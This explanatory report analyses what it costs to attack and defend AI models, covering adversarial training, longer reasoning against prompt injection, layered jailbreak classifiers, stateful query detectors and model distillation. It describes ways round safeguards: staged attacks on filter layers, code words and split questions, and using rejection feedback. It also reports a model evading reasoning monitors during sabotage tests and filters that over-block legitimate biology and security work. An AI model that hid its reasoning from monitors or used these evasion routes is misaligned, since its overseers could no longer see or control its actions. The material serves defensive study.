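The slope doesn't account for how often each side spends compute. The defender trains once, but in these experiments the attacker had to search again for every message, so the attack compute is part of c, the cost of each use in the profit formula. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each message succeeded on half of the spam messages. Adversarial training with ten times that amount, 0.001 percent of pretraining compute, cut the success rate to under 10 percent.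 The defender therefore used about as much compute as the attacker would use on ten messages.

For the largest model in this family, a millionth of the pretraining compute is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 70 seconds on a GPU at full speed. At 2 dollars an hour, that costs about 4 cents. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message could not afford it, but someone after a single valuable target would hardly notice the cost. The defender's advantage also disappears if the attacker finds one string of tokens that works on many messages. The team did not look for such a string.

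Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was more than 50 times the size of another but easier to fool. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance but used more computation.

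The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that continued, a large enough model would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, but it is a long extrapolation from adversarially trained models that had at most 11.6 billion parameters and only classified text. The trend was also less favorable to the defender when the attacker used a method that the training had not covered, and a sensible attacker would choose such a method.

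### Letting the model reason for longer

A defender can also add computation when the model is in use. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the defender can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks.

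In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the passage with a long series of misleading examples. Others used a second language model, which had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had inserted several instructions to print a particular word.

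In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Unlike adversarial training of image classifiers, longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance.

The main exception was requests for harmful help. An attacker could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not close such loopholes. Even human reviewers often disagreed on whether a reply to a request about plagiarising academic work gave general information or practical help. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who decides better with more time but still needs a clear law. In a few tests, a little extra reasoning helped the attacker at first, because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. The team also tried an attack that makes the model reason less.

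Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens, and added the word "Wait" if a model was about to stop sooner. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 percent of prompt injections, up from about 35 percent, and resisted about 80 percent of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions, up from about 60 percent. The models' handling of harmful requests hardly changed.

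The gain on prompt injections is modest for the amount of reasoning it takes. If attempts are independent, cutting the attacker's success rate from 65 to 25 percent raises the average number of attempts per success from about 1.5 to 4. The attacker needs 2.6 times as many attempts, but the model has to generate 160 times as many reasoning tokens. The operator also pays for this reasoning on every legitimate request, whereas adversarial training is mostly a one-time expense.

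Longer reasoning can also do harm if the attacker can read it, as with open-weight models and some commercial services. Wu and colleagues point out that each extra token is another chance to write something the attacker wants. If every token carries a risk p, the chance that at least one of L tokens gives something away is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration, the total risk would be about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The experiments also showed risk rising with the number of tokens. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning, the share of prompt injections that one model resisted fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as the token limit rose.

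That drop exaggerates the danger. A model may repeat an injected instruction in its reasoning and then decide to ignore it, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to control the final answer. A password, however, is compromised as soon as it appears in visible text. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes reconstruct it through clever questions. A model that uses tools while it reasons may also carry out a harmful action before it reaches its answer.

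*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for the uneven results. In its experiments, extra reasoning helped most when the model was already fairly robust, and the benefit grew as the attacked inputs more closely resembled the training data. Even light training on attacked examples can therefore make later reasoning more effective. A defender with a limited budget would do better to start with some adversarial training than to add longer reasoning to a model that has had none.

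All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but specialists have also found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in the much newer GPT-5.6. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and thinking longer about the wording often won't reveal which.

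## Putting filters around the model

A developer who cannot train a model to refuse reliably can put other checks around it. Most of these are classifiers, often smaller language models trained to recognise harmful content, and any one of them can block the exchange. An attacker has to get a single request past all of them. Whether this multiplies the attacker's effort or only adds to it depends on how often the checks fail together and on what the attacker learns from each failed attempt.

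### One request through the layers

An input filter classifies the prompt before the model writes anything, so it has no information about how the model will answer. It will probably stop a plain request for instructions for making a toxic gas, but it may miss one that the attacker has hidden in a riddle or scattered in harmless-looking pieces through a long document.

If the prompt passes, the model itself may still refuse. It is usually the most capable part of the system, so it is the best at working out what a riddle means and, if its refusal training fails, at answering it.

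While the model works, a monitor can check its written reasoning, where the hidden question may appear in plain words. The monitor misses whatever the model leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI uses these monitors mainly to catch a model that exceeds its instructions, but the same omissions would help a user who had jailbroken the model.

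Another kind of monitor, called a probe, checks the model's activations instead of its written reasoning. A probe can detect signs of a dangerous subject even when the words look harmless. But it may miss an attack that produces activations unlike those in its training examples.

Finally, an output filter checks the reply, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. If the filter checks only the reply, code words can defeat it. A harmful recipe that calls its ingredients "food flavourings" looks like cooking unless the filter also has the prompt that set up the code.

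### When layers multiply the attacker's work

Suppose each of two filters lets through one attempt in 1,000, and passing one makes an attempt no more likely to pass the other. The attacker then needs about 1,000,000 attempts on average to get one past both.

Suppose the attacker can tell which filter blocked each attempt, and can keep a trick that works on one filter while searching for one that works on the other. Each search takes about 1,000 attempts, so the two together take about 2,000. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, the attacker's bill falls from 1,000 dollars to 2 dollars. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed in *STACK* that attackers can defeat a layered system by working through its safeguards in stages.

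The attacker can also do well without any feedback if the filters tend to fail on the same inputs. The chance of passing both is

P(pass A and B) = P(pass A) × P(pass B, given that A was passed)

If half the attempts that get past filter A also get past filter B, the attacker again needs only about 2,000 attempts. This much overlap is likely when a developer builds both filters from the same model and trains them on the same data.

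A designer should therefore choose checks that fail for different reasons. Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations. The designer should also hide which layer blocked a request by always giving the same refusal after the same delay. This is difficult for a chatbot that displays its reply word by word, because a reply that stops halfway shows that the prompt got past the input filter. Holding back the reply until every check has finished would prevent this, but honest users would have to wait.

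### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described an input filter and an output filter for the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. Both filters learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for. For example, users may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry but not for help purifying restricted chemicals.

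The team generated the training data as follows:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote questions covering every category in the constitution.
2. The same kind of model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each question, and another model removed accidental refusals.
3. Programs translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invented further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
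5. The team added harmless questions from outside contractors, so that the filters would not learn to block too much.

Anthropic can change what the filters block by editing the list and generating new data. After every token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply when the estimate passes a threshold.

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants knew the system's design and could earn up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports that the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from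 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 submitted reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. One had seemed to, but only because a software fault delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply.

The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this in a simplified model of a weapons project, in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the project needs a detailed answer at all ten steps and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. An attacker who could recognise a bad answer and ask again would need only about 17 questions on average. A novice usually can't recognise a bad answer without trying the recipe, so the filters probably hinder novices much more than experts.

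But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and stopping attackers is much easier when a filter can block that much. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version using many more examples of harmless content. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent, which raised the average number of attempts per success from about 1.2 to 23.

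These figures describe different systems, though they are often quoted together. Human testers spent thousands of hours on the prototype. The version with few refusals covered only chemical weapons and had undergone only automated tests. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of subjects, the resulting system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

The team also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the human tests. Attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time against the model's own refusals alone, 2 percent when the input filter was added, and 0.5 percent with both filters. The average number of attempts per success therefore rose from about 7 to 50 to 200. However, the participants had written these prompts to defeat the full system, and an attacker facing fewer layers would write different ones.

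A public challenge in February 2025 was a tougher test of a system that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

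The 3,700 hours overstate the time the successful attack took, because they include the time spent by everyone who failed. Two people working round the clock for seven days could have spent at most 336 hours. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

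### Cheaper filters that check the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a forbidden question into pieces for the model to put together, or have the model answer in coded language. Both attacks worked because the filters checked the prompt and the reply separately.

Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but only 49 percent under one of these attacks and 32.3 percent under another. So even when the filters fail to block a request, they reduce what the attacker gains from it. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

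The team replaced the separate input and output filters with a single exchange filter, which checks the prompt and then checks the reply together with the prompt. The exchange filter was harder to beat but took 50 percent more computation than the old pair, so they looked for ways to use it less. They next built a cascade, in which a small filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger filter. The last version replaced the small filter with a probe.

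| System | Computation, relative to the old filters | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and filter in a cascade | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Paid testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions despite the old filters, taking an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange filter, after 100 hours, and none against either cascade. But experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two filters, with substantial effort and automated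 tools. An estimated 1,736 hours of testing on the final system produced only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

The probe needs so little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

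Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so an ordinary training method would teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not block a conversation.

When the probe's score is high enough, the larger filter checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

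final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and the filter together let through fewer attacks than either alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate filters, which supports the advice to combine different kinds of check. The team picked the weights that did best on these same exchanges, which makes the result look slightly too good, but equal weights did almost as well.

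In a cascade, the larger filter checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. This does not multiply the attacker's work as two filters on every exchange would. If each stage missed one attempt in 1,000, about two in 1,000 would get through, and an attacker would need about 500 attempts. The designer has to compensate by making the first stage very sensitive. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger filter, roughly 110 times the share that the system would have refused.

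The savings are better established than the gain in security. According to Anthropic, the final system adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. But testers found just one jailbreak in 198,000 queries, and a rate calculated from a single jailbreak is imprecise. If the new system were as easy to break as the old filters in the table, testers would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one jailbreak in that many queries.

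Anthropic also reports 87 percent fewer refusals than with the original system, a drop from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. The 0.38 figure is the rise in refusals measured in the original sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. Compared with the old filters' rate of 0.073 percent in the table, the reduction is about a third.

### What the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block

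It is harder to decide what to block in computer security than in chemical weapons, because defenders and criminals often need the same help. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cyber misuse. In July, Anthropic published a list of what they are meant to block:

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
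| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, even for professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing until it has better ways to allow access only to trustworthy users. The cyber classifiers are not designed to hinder CAPTCHA solving, cheating in games, theft from cryptocurrency wallets or scams that involve no malware, though other classifiers cover some of these.

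The filters block some low-risk requests by design, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold blocks more disguised attacks but also more honest requests. With the margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

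An incident in June 2026 shows how little some of this blocking may hinder attackers. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their finding led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. An attacker could have used one of those models instead, so the new classifier makes this particular attack almost no harder.

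When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. An honest user still gets an answer, but an attacker learns that a classifier has fired. This gives the attacker some feedback for the next attempt, though less than knowing which classifier it was.

### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar set of layers: the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis of usage to find and disrupt attackers. With GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that detect cyber abuse from the model's activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it concentrated on the model's refusals and on detecting abuse across several conversations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier biology safeguards began with a quick filter that only identified the topic. The first stage of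 Anthropic's cascade looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If every attempt on a given model were equally likely to work, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts per success against Astra, up from about 2.4 against Sol. The comparison may favour Astra, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, in a similar set of fixed tests, attack programs wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier models. Half of those prompts came from an attack program that supplied no training data for Astra, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

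The system card's fixed tests cover only the model, without the classifiers around it. The company says the classifiers make a jailbreak much more difficult, but the model's refusal rate doesn't show by how much. To estimate that, a tester would have to attack the complete system and also count how many jailbreaks each classifier stops that would have worked on the model alone.

OpenAI also ran tests in which an attack program adapts to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker's budget allows, so the result depends on the size of that budget. For example, a model that resists 99 percent of independent attempts would withstand 100 in a row only about 37 percent of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too.

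### What honest users pay

Anthropic's final system adds very little computation, about 1 percent. Monitoring a model's reasoning can take much more, and OpenAI says that checking all of Astra's work with tools has a "significant compute cost". But the bigger drawback of filters is usually that they block honest work.

Fable 5's safeguards have hindered biologists the most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. An update in August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development. The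 safeguards block some legitimate research because it can look the same as an attack. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against.

Security workers complained too. One practitioner told SecurityBrief US that Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of about 5 percent for Fable 5, but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in the practitioner's own tests. Terms that defenders use every day, such as CVE (the standard label for a known software flaw), often sent the request to a weaker model. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that do not appear to involve security.

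The break-even rule of Samsinger and colleagues gives a rough idea of when a filter does more good than harm. Suppose a filter stops 80 percent of attacks that would otherwise succeed and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of honest requests. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the filter is worth using once about one request in 1,600 is an attack. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, one in 1.6 million is enough. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, these thresholds rise to one in 17 and one in 16,000.

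Even a good filter will mostly block honest people when attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is an attack and the filter blocks 0.05 percent of traffic, it blocks 50 of those requests, at most one of which is the attack. The people who sent the others may be annoyed or lose a day's work, depending on what they wanted and how good the weaker model's answer is.

For weapons that could kill many people, filters seem well worth their drawbacks. Anthropic's tests suggest that filters can make finding a universal jailbreak take tens or hundreds of hours of skilled work, and may put it out of reach for most novices. The case is much weaker for low-risk cyber requests that other models will answer, because an attacker can switch models while a security worker loses a useful tool. Blocking these requests as part of a large safety margin makes sense only if it also stops attempts to reach the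 truly dangerous material.

False alarms should become less common as classifiers improve, although stronger models may make them more common again. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, cause fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch. Because the new model is more capable in cyber tasks, the company gave it a wider safety margin, and its safeguards still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

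Developers can also give some users more access than others. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with looser biology filters, and OpenAI plans to expand access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities for defensive work. This reduces the time verified researchers lose to false alarms while keeping the full set of filters for strangers. But an attacker may find it easier to steal or borrow a verified account than to beat the filters, so the protection depends on how well developers check who is using the account.

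## Detecting, limiting and pricing queries

An attacker with black-box access has to learn about a model from its answers. Suppose they want to alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody notices, but enough that an image classifier labels it a cat. Most small changes don't change the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from a single answer about what to try next. They send many slightly different versions, use the answers to work out which direction looks promising, alter the picture a little in that direction, and repeat. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that, on small photographs, one attack of this kind needed an average of about 14,700 queries per picture and another needed about 325,000.

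All of these queries pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can charge for them, slow them down, or close the accounts that send them.

### Accounts, limits and fees

If an attack needs 100,000 queries and the provider closes each account after 50, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts. The bans add $100 to the cost of the attack if an account costs 5 cents, and $40,000 if it costs $20. A provider that asks new users for a verified phone number or a credit card can therefore make an attack much more expensive without changing the model.

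Rate limits also give less protection when accounts are cheap. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, which would let the example attack finish in just under an hour. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make the attack take 100 days, but an attacker with 100 accounts would finish in one day.

Per-query fees raise an attacker's costs no matter how many accounts the attacker uses. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so 100,000 queries would cost $150. A tenfold price increase would raise this to $1,500, but honest customers would also pay ten times as much.

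All of these costs fall if somebody finds an attack that needs fewer queries. An attack that takes 1,000 queries instead of 100,000 requires only 20 accounts and $1.50 in fees.

### Stateful detection

To ban an attacker in time, the provider has to recognise the attack while it is still under way. A single altered picture may look perfectly normal, but thousands of near-copies of one picture do not. Chen and colleagues call their method stateful detection because the service remembers earlier queries. It works as follows:

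1. A small neural network, E, converts each picture into 256 numbers. The team trained it to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike, including rotated or brightened copies.
2. The service stores these numbers for each account.
3. When a new picture x arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar pictures x₁ to x₅₀ in that account's history and computes the average distance to them.
4. If the average is below a threshold τ, the service treats the query as part of an attack, clears the history and closes the account.

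In symbols, the service raises an alarm when

(1/50) Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < τ

The team set τ so that 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm. The attacker loses an account with each alarm. Both attacks still succeeded every time if the attacker could keep opening accounts, but the faster one set off an average of 288 alarms per picture and the slower one 6,377.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector by disguising the queries to look less alike. With the best disguise, the attack succeeded on 76 percent of pictures and set off 97 alarms on average. If the attacker must replace an account after each alarm, at a hypothetical price of 5 dollars per account, the accounts add 485 dollars to about 20 dollars in query fees.

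An attacker with only one account would have to avoid every alarm. Chen and colleagues assumed, in the attacker's favor, that this attacker knows exactly when the next alarm is due and can wait until the service has deleted the old queries. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, 97 such waits take more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with irrelevant pictures, but this takes about 970,000 queries and costs roughly 1,500 dollars. Storing that history costs the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user per month. Evtimov and colleagues asked designers to look for this kind of imbalance and cited the scheme as an example of a lockout.

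However, the detector misses any work that the attacker does elsewhere. Someone who prepares an altered picture on a copy of the model sends only the finished picture, which resembles nothing in the account's history. The classifier in these tests also got 8 percent of ordinary pictures wrong, so an attacker who would accept any misclassified picture could expect to find one after about 13 tries without altering any.

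Even with a false alarm rate of only 0.1 percent per query, an honest customer who sends 1,000 pictures can expect about one false alarm, and could lose the account. Chen and colleagues concede that a real service may need a lower rate.

### How attackers beat the detectors

Later detectors tried to make buying more accounts useless to the attacker. Blacklight (2022) does this by comparing each query with recent queries from all users and rejecting it if it is too similar to any of them. Blacklight stopped all six standard attacks tested in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023).

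Feng and colleagues then showed that rejections help the attacker, because each one reveals something about which queries the detector counts as similar. They adapted the six attacks to use this feedback and tried them on Blacklight and three other detectors, including the one by Chen and colleagues. On every dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99 percent of the time or more against each detector tested there.

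The detectors barely raised the price of an attack. One attack on small photographs needed about 900 queries without a detector and about 1,500 with Blacklight, and the extra queries added less than a dollar in fees. The largest increase was about 18 dollars, for an attack on larger photographs.

The attackers didn't need to disguise their queries against the detector by Chen and colleagues. Newer attacks took so few queries that they needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts. The attack with 2 accounts used 67 queries, but it counted any wrong label as a success. Attacks that aimed for a particular label needed 18 to 21 accounts, far fewer than the earlier 97. At 5 dollars each, 21 accounts cost 105 dollars.

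When the team made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it rejected 0.9 percent of honest queries instead of 0.2 percent, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. Combining Blacklight with another detector left success rates between 63 and 95 percent. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the share of attack queries that a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate.

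Several teams have since proposed repairs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. In an attack, a cluster of queries surrounds one point, then another cluster surrounds a point slightly further on, while honest queries are mostly unrelated. The attacks by Feng and colleagues succeeded 4.08 percent of the time against this method, compared with 77.63 percent against Blacklight, and the method flagged only 0.04 percent of honest queries. It works even if the attacker can create extra accounts for free. *AdvQDet* (2024), another repaired detector, caught all six adapted attacks after about three queries on average.

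A more recent fix also tracks how the model's answers change over time. A security camera sends many similar frames, which an ordinary detector can mistake for an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's confidence scores are related from one query to the next, while the camera's frames don't depend on the model's answers. Their detector caught up to 100 percent of attack sequences with at most 6 percent false alarms, compared with 42 percent for an earlier detector. Even a 6 percent rate would be far too high for a service that closed accounts automatically.

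All three repairs did well against the attack by Feng and colleagues, but that attack predates them. *AdvQDet* also considers an attacker who knows every detail of the detector, which is a fairer test. But all these results come from the detectors' own developers, and outsiders may still find cheaper attacks.

### The price of copying a model

People who want to copy a model also need queries, but the number depends on what they are copying. Some simple models give themselves away in very few answers. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, weighs and adds up features as a linear spam filter does, then adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p. If the service reveals p, anyone can reverse the conversion:

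ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker chose the features x, so the only unknowns are the n weights and b. Each query gives one equation, so n + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for the weights and b. A model with 100 features would take 101 queries, which would cost about 15 cents at $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used this approach and others to copy models on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. It also found that returning only a label, the obvious defence, makes copying less effective but does not prevent it. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the 2016 paper's more general attacks need up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations. In the example, a hundredfold increase would raise the price from 15 cents to about 15 dollars.

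Large language models have far too many parameters for anyone to recover them all this way. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted one complete layer from each of two smaller OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. Extracting it also revealed the models' width, which is how many numbers they use to represent each token: 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The team estimated that extracting the same layer from the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under 2,000 dollars in queries.

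These prices do not show a trend, because the attackers obtained different things. The 2016 team copied small models almost completely, while Carlini and colleagues recovered a small part of a much larger model, too little for a competitor to run it.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

A competitor can copy much of what a language model does by training another model on its answers, without learning any of its parameters. AI companies routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from using it on Claude.

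Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

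The average account made roughly 670 exchanges. If Anthropic had closed every account after 50 exchanges, the same campaigns would have needed about 320,000 accounts. But the companies apparently had no trouble getting accounts, because they bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned.

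Even at a hypothetical price of 5 dollars each, 24,000 accounts would cost only 120,000 dollars, which is very little for a company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself. Bans can make this kind of copying slower and more difficult, but they probably won't make it unprofitable because the potential gain is so large.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The announcement describes this evidence without publishing it, and outsiders cannot check the counts of accounts and exchanges, which come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic is also not neutral, because it competes with the three companies and uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

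Anthropic describes distillation attacks in which hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all targeting one narrow ability, such as coding. Some accounts also shared payment methods or synchronised their requests. A detector that looks for near-copies of a single picture would have been little use against these attacks, because distillation needs varied questions. Anthropic then built tools to find coordinated accounts and tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited the programmes for these groups most.

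*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whole batches of traffic in a similar spirit. It converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning, then compares a batch B of recent queries with a collection A of trusted ones:

difference = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the two groups cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the terms roughly cancel. If B contains an unusual number of coding exercises, the difference grows, even though each exercise looks harmless. The developer needs only honest traffic to set the alarm threshold. The method worked across fourteen combinations of attacks and normal traffic, including batches that mixed several users. An alarm on a mixed batch does not identify the attacker, so the provider still has to find the responsible accounts before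 closing any.

### Charging suspicious users in computing time

Banning a user is a severe response to what may be a false alarm, so a provider could instead gradually increase the computation required for each query as the user's behaviour becomes more suspicious. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, do this by making the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. Cryptographers proposed such puzzles in the early 1990s to deter junk mail by requiring computation to send each message.

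The method has five steps:

1. The provider splits its training data among many separate models, 50 in the tests on photographs, and has them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. If they are divided, it reveals more, and the query gets a higher score.
2. The provider adds up the scores of all the user's queries and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The difference is x.
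3. It sets the time the next puzzle should take to aˣ, where a is slightly more than 1, so the time grows faster and faster as x increases.
4. It converts this time into a difficulty k.
5. The user's computer receives a piece of text and searches for an ending that makes the text's hash begin with k zeros. A hash is a string of ones and zeros that a program computes from a text and that nobody can predict without running the program.

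Finding the right ending takes 2ᵏ tries on average, so 20 zeros take about a million tries and 21 take about two million. The provider needs only one try to check the solution before releasing the answer, and the puzzle doesn't make the answer less accurate.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Sender of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
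|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
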